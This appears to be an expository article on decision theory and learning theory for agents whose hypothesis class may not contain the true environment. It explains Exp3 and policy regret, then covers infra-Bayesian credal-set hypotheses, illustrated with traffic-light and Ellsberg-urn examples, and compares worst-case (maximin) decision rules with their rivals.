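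The estimates are right on average but can be very large, which raises the regret. In the proof, the term η²/8 becomes η²/2 times the sum of p_i × (estimated loss)² over the K arms. Arm i contributes only when the agent draws it, which happens with probability p_i, so its expected contribution is p_i × p_i × (ℓ_i/p_i)² = ℓ_i², and the expected sum is at most K. The regret is then at most (ln K)/η + ηKT/2, and the best choice of η makes this bound √(2TK ln K). For ten arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 679, compared with 107 when the agent sees all ten losses each round.

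No other method can have a much lower worst-case regret than Exp3. Every bandit algorithm has a regret of at least order √(KT) on some problems, according to the survey *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020), and more intricate algorithms remove Exp3's extra logarithmic factor. Exp3 is also fast. A plain implementation takes time proportional to K in each round, and *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) reduces this to a constant expected time. Kosoy and Pathak note that Exp3 is good enough even for hypotheses that describe only part of the environment, provided that there are finitely many arms. A more elaborate theory is therefore justified only for problems with many arms, or problems where actions have consequences beyond the current round.

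### When the environment reacts

Exp3 has low best-in-hindsight regret, which means it earns nearly as much as the best fixed arm would have earned if the environment had reacted just as it did to the agent's actual choices. But playing a different arm might have changed those reactions.

Suppose an agent has two actions, and its first choice fixes its reward at either 1 or 0.5 in every later round. Over 1,000 rounds, an agent that chose wrongly earns about 500 points less than it could have. But its best-in-hindsight regret is zero, because both actions would have earned 0.5 in each later round.

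Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that the benchmark describes an impossible situation, in which the environment responds to one sequence of actions while the agent secretly plays another. They propose policy regret instead. Write r_t(x_1, …, x_t) for the reward in round t after the actions x_1 to x_t, and let the agent play X_1, …, X_T. The two measures are then

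best-in-hindsight regret = max over y of E Σ [r_t(X_1, …, X_{t−1}, y) − r_t(X_1, …, X_t)],

policy regret = max over y of Σ r_t(y, …, y) − E Σ r_t(X_1, …, X_t).

They agree when rewards depend only on the current action. In the example above, the agent's policy regret is about 500.

Low best-in-hindsight regret can even require bad play. For example, an agent might play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that uses Tit for Tat. Mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays each 1, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. Whichever move the opponent makes, defecting pays at least one point more than cooperating, so each round of cooperation adds at least one point to the agent's regret against constant defection. An agent with low regret must therefore defect in nearly every round, which earns it about 1 per round, while constant cooperation would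 have earned it 3.

An environment that contains a copy of the learner can cause the same problem. Arora and colleagues consider one that repeats Exp3's calculations and sets each arm's loss to Exp3's current probability of playing it. If Exp3 plays the first of two arms with probability p, its expected loss that round is p² + (1 − p)², which is never below one half, so its expected loss over 10,000 rounds is at least 5,000. If the agent had always played the first arm, the copy's probability for that arm would have fallen towards zero, and at the learning rate given above the agent's total loss would have been about 83. Exp3's guarantee still holds, because it compares Exp3 with each arm on the losses set during Exp3's own run, and on those neither arm would have lost much less than 5,000.

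Policy regret is the more sensible measure, but no agent can keep it low in every environment. Arora and colleagues prove this with an environment that contains one trap. Any learner choosing among K actions must give at least one of them a probability of at least 1/K in the first round. If the learner takes that action first, the reward is 0 in every later round; otherwise it is 1 in every later round. Over T rounds, the learner's expected shortfall is therefore at least (T − 1)/K, which grows in proportion to T. More careful exploration would not help, because the learner makes this irreversible choice before it has seen any data.

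Arora and colleagues give a method that works when rewards depend only on the current action and the m actions before it. The agent plays each chosen action for a batch of τ rounds and passes the average reward to an ordinary bandit algorithm as if it came from a single round. Earlier choices affect only the first m rounds of each batch. Longer batches reduce their effect on the average but leave the algorithm with fewer decisions to learn from. With Exp3, the best batch length over T rounds is of order T^(1/3), which gives policy regret of order T^(2/3). Ignoring constants, that is about 10,000 points in a million rounds, compared with about 1,000 for ordinary regret. Tit for Tat responds only to the previous move, so an agent that plays in batches would learn that cooperating earns more. The method doesn't help the agent whose first action fixed its payoff forever.

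### Too many arms

Exp3's bound grows with the square root of the number of arms, so it is useless once there are as many arms as rounds. This difficulty is inherent in the task. If one arm out of infinitely many gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0, an agent that can try only T arms will almost certainly never find the rewarding arm. Kosoy and Pathak note that impossibility results like this are easy to prove for infinite classes of strategies, and they consider large finite classes hopeless as well.

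The agent can succeed if it can learn about some arms by trying others. Suppose the arms are the points between 0 and 1, and in any round the rewards of two arms differ by at most the distance between them. The agent can then run Exp3 on 50 evenly spaced arms. Over a million rounds, its regret against the best of the 50 is at most about 20,000. Using only these arms adds at most another 10,000 to its regret against the best arm overall, because every arm is within 0.01 of one of the 50. Another common assumption is that the reward is a linear function of the arm.

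Such assumptions about the environment can be false. Appel and Kosoy (2025) make this criticism of linear adversarial bandits in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. The linear function may change arbitrarily from round to round, but the environment must still have a simple and complete description within each round. An agent that learns this way therefore still partly depends on realisability.

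### Problems with states

Long lists are hard to avoid when actions change the agent's situation. In a Markov decision process, the environment is in one of several states, and the current state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Each episode lasts H steps, called the horizon, and then the environment resets. A policy here assigns an action to each state, so 20 states and two actions allow 2^20 policies, or about a million. If the agent treated each policy as an arm, Exp3's bound would be too loose to guarantee anything until about 29 million episodes had passed.

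A cleverer method might learn about many policies from the same episode. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?*, investigate when this is possible. They ask how many episodes the agent needs to find a policy within ε of the best one in its class, when that class may not contain the best policy overall. For the hardest classes, an older result puts the number at no less than the order of

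min(A^H, number of policies, number of states × A)/ε²,

where A is the number of actions. With two actions and 50 steps, A^H is about 10^15, so the agent has no realistic chance unless there are few policies or few states.

Some large classes are much easier. Suppose every policy in the class takes action 1 in a single state and action 0 everywhere else. There may be billions of such policies, but each can depart from the all-zero path only once per episode. Jia and colleagues measure this with the spanning capacity, which is the number of different state-action pairs that the policies in the class can reach at any one step, in whichever deterministic environment makes this number largest. For the class above, it is only H + 1. If the agent has a simulator that it can start in any state, the spanning capacity determines how many samples it needs, up to a factor of H times the logarithm of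 the number of policies.

Without a simulator, a small spanning capacity is not enough. Jia and colleagues prove this with an environment that contains 2^(2H) combination locks and assigns the agent one at random in each episode. In a small share of the locks, the right sequence of actions raises the chance of a reward at the end from one half to three quarters. With a simulator, the agent could return to the same lock and try again, but in ordinary play it will almost never see a lock twice. For some classes, the number of episodes needed without a simulator therefore grows exponentially with H, while the spanning capacity grows far more slowly. The proof applies to an agent that must come within about 2^(−√H) of the best policy, a requirement that becomes stricter as episodes get longer. Jia and colleagues also give an algorithm that avoids the problem if the class has a small spanning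 capacity and every policy in it differs from a few core policies only in ways that involve a small set of states.

Li examines whether other kinds of help would make agnostic learning feasible. One is an expert that reports how good any action would be in any state. If the class contains the expert's policy, the number of samples needed grows with the number of actions, the horizon and only the logarithm of the number of policies. Otherwise, it can grow in proportion to the spanning capacity. Letting the agent start from a well-chosen spread of states is not enough on its own, and neither is letting it return to states it has already visited. But Li shows that the two together are enough in some environments where a few hidden states generate a vast number of observations.

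Researchers have also assumed that one hypothesis is nearly right, which gives a regret bound that includes T times the hypothesis's distance from the truth. Appel and Kosoy object that the hypothesis usually has to be close to the truth in every state, whereas realistic approximations tend to be accurate only in particular regions.

All these results concern a fixed Markov decision process. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, let an opponent influence the rewards and the movement between states, and hide the opponent's actions from the agent. They prove that over K episodes, any algorithm can suffer a regret against the best policy in hindsight of at least order

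min(√(2^H K), K).

Their example has only two states per step and two actions. The right action at each step depends on the label of the current state and on one bit of a fixed secret code. In every episode the opponent relabels the states at random, so the agent can't tell from the next label whether it acted correctly. It gets the high reward at the end only if every step was right, so it must guess among 2^H codes. For 30 steps that is over a billion codes, and the agent's regret grows in proportion to K until K is about that large.

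The benchmark can also be too high for any agent to reach. In a game from *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (2022), both players choose a bit at each of H steps, and the agent scores a point if their last bits match. The opponent chooses every bit by tossing a fair coin, so there is nothing to learn and no agent can expect to win more than half the episodes. But suppose the list includes every strategy that chooses its last bit according to the opponent's earlier ones. With fewer than 2^(H−2) episodes, most sequences of earlier bits occur only once, so some strategy on the list matches the opponent's last bit in nearly all of those episodes. That strategy would have won at least three quarters of all the episodes, which makes the agent's regret at least a quarter of a point per episode.

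Tian and colleagues respond by lowering the benchmark to the minimax value of the game, the expected reward the agent could guarantee against any opponent if it knew the rules. Their algorithm's regret against this value is of order K^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, and it does not require observing the opponent's actions. Appel and Kosoy cite the exponential lower bound as a reason for using a similar benchmark, which they call maximin regret, in a more general framework. The reward an agent can guarantee depends on what the opponent can do, so an agent that aims for this value needs hypotheses about the limits of its environment.

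## How can a hypothesis state constraints instead of describing the world?

An ordinary hypothesis gives one probability distribution over outcomes for each action, while a hypothesis in infra-Bayesianism gives a set of distributions. The environment may use any distribution in the set and switch between them from round to round. Such a hypothesis can be exactly true even if nobody could describe the world in full.

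### Sets of permitted distributions

A set-valued hypothesis M assigns a credal set M(a) to every action a. A credal set is a nonempty, closed and convex set of distributions, in this case over outcomes. Let θ(h)(a) be the distribution that the environment θ uses when the history so far is h and the agent takes action a. Appel and Kosoy call θ consistent with M if

θ(h)(a) ∈ M(a) for every history h and every action a.

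If the real environment is consistent with M, then M is a true hypothesis.

The set M(a) is the same after every history, but the environment's distribution within it can change. That distribution may vary from one round to the next, depend on something the agent did a hundred rounds ago, or follow a pattern too complicated for any computer to work out. M is still true as long as the distribution stays inside the set. M is an ordinary hypothesis if every set has only one member, and it is true of every environment if every set contains all distributions.

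The copied bits show how much this can save. Here the outcome of a round is one of the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11, and the agent's guesses don't change which pairs the copying rule permits. The rule is therefore the same set for every action:

C(a) = {P : P(01) = 0 and P(10) = 0}.

Each member of this set divides the whole probability between 00 and 11, so the single number P(00) identifies it.

Every sequence of first bits obeys the rule. In a round where the first bit is 0, the environment outputs 00 with certainty, which is the member of the set with P(00) = 1, and in a round where the first bit is 1, it uses the member with P(00) = 0. The rule also holds if the first bits come from a coin whose bias drifts, or from an opponent who studies the agent's past guesses, because P(00) is still a number between 0 and 1. One set-valued hypothesis therefore covers all the sequences of first bits,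 which took 2^T ordinary hypotheses to list for T rounds.

Constraints can also concern probabilities. The condition P(01) + P(10) ≤ 0.01 requires the second bit to match the first with a probability of at least 0.99. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) gives the example of a process that produces the symbols 0, 1 and 2, each with a probability of at least 0.1. This describes any process seen through a sensor that outputs a random symbol 30 per cent of the time. The random readings give each symbol a probability of 0.1, and the underlying process can distribute the other 0.7 in any way.

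### Why the sets are closed and convex

A convex set contains every mixture of its members. Suppose a designer thinks that a coin's chance of heads in each round is either 0.25 or 0.75. These two distributions alone are not a convex set, because mixing them equally gives a 0.5 chance of heads. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, explains why adding the mixtures is harmless if the agent judges each action by its lowest expected reward over the set. A mixture's expected reward is an average of its parts' expected rewards, so it can't be below the lowest of them. A bet that pays 1 on heads has a lowest expected reward of 0.25 with or without the mixtures. If the environment can select either distribution, it can also select one at random, and the agent then faces a mixture anyway.

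A closed set contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. If the permitted chances of heads were all the numbers above 0.25, the bet would have no lowest expected reward, because the expected reward could get arbitrarily close to 0.25 without reaching it. Adding 0.25 to the set gives the expected reward a minimum and changes nothing else.

Mixing erases a distinction that matters for learning, between a coin whose bias is always 0.25 or always 0.75 and a coin whose bias may change every round. For the first coin, the designer should write two hypotheses with one distribution each, so that the agent can find out which is true. For the second, the designer should write one hypothesis that permits any bias from 0.25 to 0.75 in each round. In general, separate hypotheses should differ in what stays constant, and each should allow for whatever may vary unpredictably.

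### Traffic lights

Kosoy's thesis applies this division to a small city. One road runs from a residential neighbourhood to the beach, another from the neighbourhood to the cinema, and a third crosses both. Nobody turns at the two intersections, so at each one either the leisure traffic or the cross traffic has a green light. Every day the agent sets the lengths of the green and red lights for beach traffic (g₁ and r₁) and for cinema traffic (g₂ and r₂). The outcome is the number of trips that day to the beach (b), to the cinema (c) and along the cross road (d), each scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

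The reward is minus the total time that drivers spend at red lights. A driver heading for the beach meets a red light with probability r₁/(g₁ + r₁) and then waits r₁/2 on average. The expected wait is the product of the two, r₁²/(2(g₁ + r₁)). The cross traffic waits while the beach traffic has green, so its expected wait there is g₁²/(2(g₁ + r₁)). Weighting these waits by the number of trips and adding the second intersection gives

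total wait = ½ [(r₁²b + g₁²d)/(g₁ + r₁) + (r₂²c + g₂²d)/(g₂ + r₂)].

Kosoy assumes that the residents want a constant amount of leisure, but that their choice between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films on show and even the lights themselves. The expected number of leisure trips is therefore an unknown constant θ₁, and the expected number of trips on the cross road is another, θ₂. The hypothesis for a given pair of constants permits

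{P : E[b + c] = θ₁ and E[d] = θ₂}.

The hypothesis class contains one such set for each pair of values between 0 and 1. No hypothesis constrains how b + c divides into b and c.

Suppose θ₁ is 0.6, θ₂ is 0.4, and each light has a 60-second cycle. The table compares two settings at the extreme splits.

| Red light for leisure traffic | Total wait if all go to the beach | Total wait if all go to the cinema |
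|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds on both roads | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| 20 seconds to the beach, 40 to the cinema | 8.7 | 14.7 |

Every other split gives a total between the two extremes. The second setting does better when everyone goes to the beach, but its worst permitted result is 14.7, so an agent that plans for the worst case prefers the first.

The agent still has to learn the two constants, because the best setting depends on them. For the values above and the same 60-second cycle, the setting with the best worst case gives leisure traffic a red light for about 34 seconds on both roads. If θ₁ were 0.2 and θ₂ were 0.8, the best duration would be about 53 seconds. The agent can estimate both constants from the trip counts, since the average of b + c over many days approaches θ₁ however the residents split. Estimating them from the total wait alone would be harder. Kosoy remarks that feedback beyond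 the reward is important in this framework.

A stochastic bandit would not fit the example because it requires each setting to have a fixed distribution of rewards. The second setting's expected wait could be 8.7 in a hot month and 14.7 in a wet one, and the residents may change their habits in response to earlier settings.

Ordinary adversarial bandits allow rewards to change, but with infinitely many light settings they work only if similar settings give similar rewards on the same day. Residents might all abandon the cinema once its red light exceeds 45 seconds, so settings of 44 and 46 seconds could have very different results, and the threshold could change from day to day. In Kosoy's approach, only the set of permitted distributions has to depend on the action in a regular way, and in this example it doesn't depend on the action at all. The residents' choice within the set can change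 arbitrarily.

Kosoy describes the example as extremely simplistic. It assumes that the expected total is θ₁ after every history, which is a stronger assumption than it may look. If a heatwave brings out people who would otherwise have stayed at home, every hypothesis in the class is false. The designer could allow for this with weaker hypotheses that permit an expected total between, say, 0.5 and 0.7, but the agent's guarantee would then be weaker.

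The permitted set can also change with the action, as in Kosoy's example of a doctor who adjusts a patient's medicines every month. Studies have established how the chance of one symptom depends on the doses, up to a constant that differs between patients. A second symptom is unpredictable. The studies also give the chance of a third symptom for each combination of the other two being present or absent, again up to unknown constants. For each choice of doses, the permitted set contains every distribution with the right chances for the first and third symptoms, however often the second appears.

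### The adversary as a way of speaking

Theorists usually describe the choice within the set as an adversary's move. In Kosoy and Pathak, the adversary picks the true hypothesis before the first round. In each round, the agent chooses an arm, the adversary chooses a distribution from that arm's set, and the agent sees an outcome drawn from that distribution. A guarantee proved for this game holds for every way of choosing the distributions, even when nobody is attacking the agent.

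The residents of the small city are not trying to lengthen the queues, and the hypothesis doesn't claim that they are. The definition of consistency contains no mention of reward, so a true hypothesis implies nothing about whether the environment is hostile, indifferent or helpful. Kosoy's thesis notes that the mathematics is the same as for a game between two players with opposed interests, but that the opponent here only represents caution about uncertainty that the agent can't express in probabilities. Diffractor, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, calls the imagined opponent Murphy, and points out that an agent with no real adversary will do better than its guaranteed minimum. (Diffractor is the name under which Alexander Appel posts.)

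Sometimes the adversary is partly real. Appel and Kosoy give the example of an AI system that manages an investment portfolio while other traders study its past behaviour to profit at its expense. The same kind of hypothesis also works for their example of a household robot surrounded by people whose reactions to it are hard to predict but mostly well meant.

### Where the idea comes from

Philosophers and statisticians used sets of probabilities long before anyone used them as hypotheses for a learning agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* starts with John Maynard Keynes, who argued in 1921 that probabilities cannot always be compared as numbers. The philosopher Isaac Levi introduced credal sets, and the statistician Peter Walley developed them further in 1991, according to the *imprecise probability* entry in nLab, an online mathematics reference.

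In this older tradition, a set of probability functions usually represents one person's state of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee, with each function representing one member's opinions. An infra-Bayesian agent instead starts with many sets, treats each as a claim about its environment, and tries to find out which hold.

Economists had a similar idea. Epstein, Kaido and Seo (2016), in *Robust Confidence Regions for Incomplete Models*, call an economic model incomplete if it gives no probabilistic prediction even when you know all its parameters. The traffic model is incomplete in this sense, because you still couldn't say how likely a crowded beach is if you knew both constants.

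Kosoy's 2017 paper also used the word "incomplete", for models that are convex sets of distributions over infinite sequences of observations. Its opening example was the copying rule. Its main theorem is that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose forecasts converge, with probability one, to every model on the list that is true. The theorem covers only forecasting, in which the observer takes no actions.

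Adding actions proved harder than expected. Diffractor recounts that the original plan was to write a short summary of Kosoy's posts on incomplete models, but the mathematics didn't work. Diffractor and Kosoy could not find a good rule for updating a set of environments on new evidence. They solved this by generalising credal sets to infradistributions, which also record the reward at stake on branches of history that did not occur. The post that introduced the framework appeared on 26 August 2020, according to LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism*. A note on the post now describes its notation as obsolete and recommends a newer introduction by Brittany Gelb.

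Kosoy's thesis then returned to plain credal sets for the simpler case of bandits, and Appel and Kosoy extended its results a year later. For examples of situations where probabilities are not enough, Kosoy and Pathak refer readers to the researcher David Dalrymple (davidad), who published a short introduction in July 2026.

Several neighbouring fields use related ideas. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026) explains that a hypothesis in a partial concept class may leave some inputs without a label but never permits more than one label for an input, while a set-valued hypothesis can permit several. A smoothed adversary cannot put too much probability on any one outcome. This constraint also defines a credal set, but Kosoy and Pathak point out that the learner knows the set in advance and doesn't have to discover it. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) uses set-valued hypotheses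 for predicting labels and lets the learner answer with several labels at once. The answer is correct if it includes the actual label and no label that the true hypothesis excludes.

### Several true hypotheses at once

Many set-valued hypotheses can be true together, whereas at most one ordinary hypothesis can give the right distribution after every history and action. Suppose that in every round the first bit has at least a 70 per cent chance of being 1, and the second bit copies it. All five hypotheses in the table are then true. The agent earns a point for each correct guess. For each hypothesis, the table gives the lowest expected score the agent could get if it guesses 1 for the first bit, then guesses that the second bit will match the actual first bit.

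| True hypothesis | Lowest expected score |
|---|---|
| Everything is permitted | 0 |
| The first bit is 1 with probability at least 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The bits match with probability at least 0.99 | 0.99 |
| The bits always match | 1 |
| The bits always match, and the first is 1 with probability at least 0.7 | 1.7 |

One hypothesis is stronger than another if, for every action, it permits only some of what the other permits. Whenever the stronger hypothesis is true, the weaker one is too. The stronger one's lowest expected reward is also at least as high, because removing members from a set can't lower its minimum. Some pairs are not ordered this way. For example, the second and fourth hypotheses in the table each permit something that the other excludes.

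The agent doesn't have to choose one of these hypotheses as the truth. Appel and Kosoy observe that an agent with low regret against every hypothesis in its class will earn, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. With all five hypotheses in the class, the agent is guaranteed an average of nearly 1.7 points per round in the long run. With only the first four, the guarantee is lower, even though the second and fourth together imply the fifth. A designer therefore has reason to include combinations of constraints as well as separate ones, though this makes the class larger.

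Unlike the Bayesian agent's copying hypothesis, the set C contains no forecast of the first bits, so they can't count against it.

### Has realisability only been moved?

Kosoy and Pathak still assume that the class contains the true hypothesis. One fair objection is that this is the old assumption in a new form, and that a designer who couldn't list the true environment may be just as unable to list a true constraint. In the 2017 paper, Kosoy called the new condition "partially realizable".

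The objection is right that an assumption remains, but the new assumption is much easier to satisfy. An ordinary hypothesis is false if it gets any detail wrong, even one that doesn't affect the reward, whereas a constraint is true of any world that doesn't violate it, however detailed that world is. For example, the copying rule would hold even if the first bits came from an opponent that runs the agent's own program, which the agent could never model exactly.

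In principle, a designer could start from an exact description that needs far too much computation to use, and keep only the consequences that the agent has the resources to compute. Diffractor describes the aim similarly, as behaving well in any environment that has some easily computed properties to exploit.

A hypothesis that states constraints can be true and still guarantee little. The hypothesis that permits everything is true of every world, so adding it to the class makes any problem realisable. But it guarantees no more than the worst outcome of the safest action, which is often nothing. How much reward the agent is guaranteed depends on the strongest true hypothesis in the class, and so on what the designer thought to include. Appel and Kosoy suggest that in rich environments constraints may be much easier to specify and learn than a full model. This is plausible, but they support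 it with sketches of possible applications, not data.

The definition also excludes some rules that most people would call nearly true. Suppose the second bit matches the first in 999 rounds out of every 1,000 and always differs in the last. The rule that the bits match with probability at least 0.99 is then false, because the definition applies to each round separately and the probability of a match is zero after some histories. Any true hypothesis has to allow the probability of a mismatch to be 1 in every round, so it guarantees nothing to an agent that copies the first bit.

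Actions with permanent effects cause a similar loss. In the trap described by Arora and colleagues, a wrong start makes every later action earn 0. Since M(a) can't vary with the history, every true hypothesis must permit a reward of 0 for every action. The class then contains a true hypothesis, but that hypothesis guarantees the agent nothing, even if the agent started well and will earn 1 in every later round. To distinguish a good start from a wrong one, a hypothesis has to let the permitted set depend on the situation the agent's earlier actions created.

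## Why plan for the worst case, and what counts as success?

A set-valued hypothesis gives each action a range of expected rewards, so an agent needs a rule for comparing ranges. In infra-Bayesianism the agent compares their lower ends. Appel and Kosoy write the worst-case value of an action a under a hypothesis M as

f^M(a) = min over P ∈ M(a) of E_P[r(a, o)],

where o is the outcome and r is the known reward function. An agent that knows M to be true, and knows nothing more, picks the action with the highest worst-case value. That highest value is the maximin value of M. The rule looks pessimistic, but many people seem to follow something like it when they bet.

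### Ellsberg's urns

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) describes choices that many reasonable people make deliberately, although no assignment of probabilities can account for them. In the example Kosoy uses, one urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls. A second urn also holds 100 red and black balls, but nobody knows how many are red. Someone draws a ball from each urn, and you can buy bets that pay $100 if a ball is the colour you named. Most people value bets on red and black equally within each urn, but they value a bet on the first urn more than a bet on the second.

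Kosoy uses prices to show why a Bayesian can't have these preferences. Suppose you think a ball has probability q of being red, and you pay p dollars for a bet that pays $100 if it is. Your expected gain is 100q − p, so you should pay up to 100q dollars. By the same reasoning, you should pay up to 100(1 − q) dollars for the bet on black. For either urn, these two prices add up to $100 whatever q is. But if someone would pay up to $50 for either bet on the first urn and up to $40 for either bet on the second, their prices for the second urn add up to only $80.

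The worst-case rule allows these prices. Suppose the set for the second urn includes every chance of red from 0.4 to 0.6. The bet on red is then worth 100 × 0.4 = $40 in the worst case, and the bet on black is worth 100 × (1 − 0.6) = $40. The two prices needn't add up to $100 because the worst case for the bet on red is an urn with 40 red balls, while the worst case for the bet on black is an urn with 60. For the first urn, the set contains only the distribution with q = 0.5, so both bets are worth $50.

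### Which preferences fit the rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, worked out exactly which preferences amount to this rule. An option in their theory assigns a lottery to every possible state of the world. Mixing two options means that, in every state, the agent gets one option's lottery with a fixed probability and the other's lottery otherwise. The version that Gilboa and Schmeidler published in 1989 has the same six axioms:

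- The agent can rank any two options, and its rankings are transitive.
- If the agent prefers one option to another, it still does after mixing both, in the same proportions, with a lottery that is the same in every state. The converse also holds. (Certainty-independence)
- If the agent prefers f to g and g to h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g, and some other mixture of them is worse.
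- An option that is at least as good as another in every state is at least as good overall.
- If the agent is indifferent between two options, it likes any mixture of them at least as much as either one. (Uncertainty aversion)
- The agent is not indifferent between all options.

Certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion are the two departures from the usual axioms of expected utility. The usual theory has a stronger independence axiom, in which the agent may mix both options with any third option. Suppose you are indifferent between red and black in the second urn. Under the stronger axiom, you must stay indifferent when each bet is mixed equally with the bet on black, so an equal mixture of red and black must be worth the same to you as black alone. But the mixture has a 0.5 chance of paying $100 whatever the urn contains, whereas the bet on black may have a chance of only 0.4.

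The two bets hedge each other, and Gilboa and Schmeidler object that the stronger axiom ignores hedging. Certainty-independence covers only mixing with a lottery that is the same in every state, which can't hedge anything, so it permits a preference for the mixture of the two bets. A Bayesian also satisfies all six axioms, but one who is indifferent between the two bets is also indifferent between each bet and the mixture.

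Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that an agent satisfies the first five axioms if and only if it ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some nonempty, closed and convex set of probability distributions. If the sixth axiom also holds, the agent's preferences determine the set uniquely. Gilboa and Schmeidler construct the set from distributions that give a chosen option exactly the value the agent gives it, and give every other option at least the value the agent gives that one. For the bet on red, an urn with 40 red balls provides such a distribution. With that urn, the bet on red is worth $40, which matches the agent's value, and the bet on black is worth $60, which is more than the agent's value of $40. The set consists of all such distributions, together with their mixtures and limits.

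The theorem shows what an agent commits itself to by following the rule, but it doesn't justify aversion to uncertainty, since that is one of its axioms. Gilboa and Schmeidler also mention a second interpretation, in which the set contains the possible distributions in a statistical problem. The rule is then the minimax criterion of the statistician Abraham Wald. In 1950, Wald considered it generally reasonable when the experimenter has no prior distribution or doesn't know it. This interpretation is closer to infra-Bayesianism, where the set is a claim about the environment.

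### When a coin toss helps

A Bayesian never gains by choosing at random, because the expected value of a random choice is an average over the options, and at least one option is at least as good as that average. An agent that plans for the worst case can gain by choosing at random, as the table shows for the second urn, where the chance of red is between 0.4 and 0.6.

| Choice | Ball is red | Ball is black | Worst-case value |
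|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red | $100 | $0 | $40 |
| Bet on black | $0 | $100 | $40 |
| Toss a fair coin to pick the colour | $50 on average | $50 on average | $50 |

The coin helps only if the contents of the urn can't depend on how the coin lands. In a bandit problem, an environment consistent with a hypothesis may respond differently to different actions. For example, the urn could hold 40 red balls whenever the agent bets on red and 60 red balls whenever it bets on black, and then the coin wouldn't help. Kosoy solves this by treating each way of randomising as a separate action. The hypothesis can then include the assumption that the ball is independent of the coin, if the designer has reason to think so.

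### Rival rules

Other rules use the same set of distributions differently. Levi calls an option E-admissible if it has the highest expected reward under at least one distribution in the set, and permits the agent to take any such option. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested minimax regret, which compares each option with the best option under each distribution and picks the one whose largest shortfall is smallest. A third rule, usually credited to the economist Leonid Hurwicz, ranks options by a weighted average of their worst and best expected rewards.

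Suppose an urn holds 100 balls, between 40 and 90 of them red, and you can take either $45 for certain or a bet that pays $100 if a ball drawn at random is red.

| Rule | Certain $45 | Bet on red | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case value | 45 | 40 | Certain $45 |
| Average of worst and best, equally weighted | 45 | 65 | Bet |
| Largest shortfall (minimax regret) | 45 | 5 | Bet |
| E-admissibility | Best with fewer than 45 red balls | Best with more than 45 | Either |

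The worst-case rule gives up a possible gain of $45 to avoid a possible loss of $5. This is the usual objection to the rule, and it seems hard to deny for a single decision like this one. But each alternative also has problems.

Adding an option that the agent doesn't choose can change which of the other options minimax regret selects. If the agent is also offered a bet that pays $160 on black, that bet is worth $96 with 40 red balls. The certain payment then falls short of the best option by up to $51, and the bet on red by up to $56. The new bet falls short by up to $74, because with 90 red balls it is worth only $16 and the bet on red is worth $90. The agent therefore switches from the bet on red to the certain $45, even though the worst-case values of those two options haven't changed.

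E-admissibility often doesn't single out one option. *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from “risk-averse” preferences* (2007) defends sets of probabilities as a model of belief and finds that they can make Ellsberg's choices rationally permissible. But these sets alone don't explain why an agent would have one definite preference. Levi adds secondary considerations of risk or security, so worst cases matter again at a later stage.

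E-admissibility does expose a fault in the worst-case rule when the agent can't randomise. If the agent facing the urn with 40 to 60 red balls is offered $45 for certain as well as the two bets, the worst-case rule picks the $45, because each bet might be worth only $40. But one of the bets is worth at least $50 whatever the urn contains, so no distribution in the set makes the certain payment best. The fault disappears if the agent can toss a coin to choose between the bets, because that is worth $50 whatever the urn contains. With finitely many options and outcomes, the minimax theorem of game theory implies that a worst-case choice among all random mixtures of the options is always optimal under some distribution in the set.

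No rule for making decisions under severe uncertainty has won general acceptance. In a thesis at the London School of Economics, Bradley reviews several, including Levi's and a more permissive one that Walley favoured. Bradley's conclusions are "largely negative", because, Bradley argues, such decisions are bound to be difficult. The worst-case rule can also lead an agent to reverse a preference after getting new information, which matters most when actions have lasting effects.

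### Beliefs and attitudes to risk

Another criticism is that the rule mixes up what an agent believes with how much risk it will bear. Suppose two people know only that between 40 and 60 of the 100 balls in an urn are red. One will pay up to $40 for a bet on either colour that pays $100, and the other will pay up to $45. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem derives the set of probabilities from a person's preferences, so the second person's set runs from 0.45 to 0.55, even though she knows no more about the urn than the first. She is only more willing to take risks, but someone who saw only her prices couldn't tell whether she was bolder or had more information.

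The infra-Bayesian definitions separate belief from caution, because whether a hypothesis is true doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. The agent's caution comes entirely from judging each action by its minimum expected payoff over the set. If the urn has 42 red balls, the hypothesis that the probability of red is between 0.45 and 0.55 is false, and a guarantee of $45 based on it fails. A designer who finds the agent too timid therefore isn't justified in narrowing the sets without evidence for the narrower ones.

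In a theory of learning, the agent should take the minimum rather than follow a milder rule because the minimum is guaranteed. If M is true, action a earns at least f^M(a) on average in every round, however the environment behaves within the set. An equally weighted average of the worst and best cases gives the bet on the urn with 40 to 90 red balls a score of $65, but the bet may earn only $40 on average forever without the environment breaking any constraint. Nobody can therefore prove that an agent will earn the averaged score, although that kind of score may describe people's attitudes better.

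### Regret against a guarantee

To judge a learning agent, theorists compare its reward with the best guarantee it could have had if it had known the hypothesis from the start. Appel and Kosoy define the regret of an algorithm π against a hypothesis M over T rounds as

REG(π, M, T) = max over θ consistent with M of [T · max_a f^M(a) − E Σ r(a_t, o_t)].

The difference in square brackets is the maximin regret in one environment θ. It equals the number of rounds times the maximin value of M, minus π's expected total reward in θ. Taking the maximum gives the regret in the consistent environment where π does worst.

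REG can't be negative, because an environment that always responds with the worst permitted distribution holds every agent, even one that knows M, to at most the maximin value per round. In a more favorable environment, the maximin regret can be well below zero.

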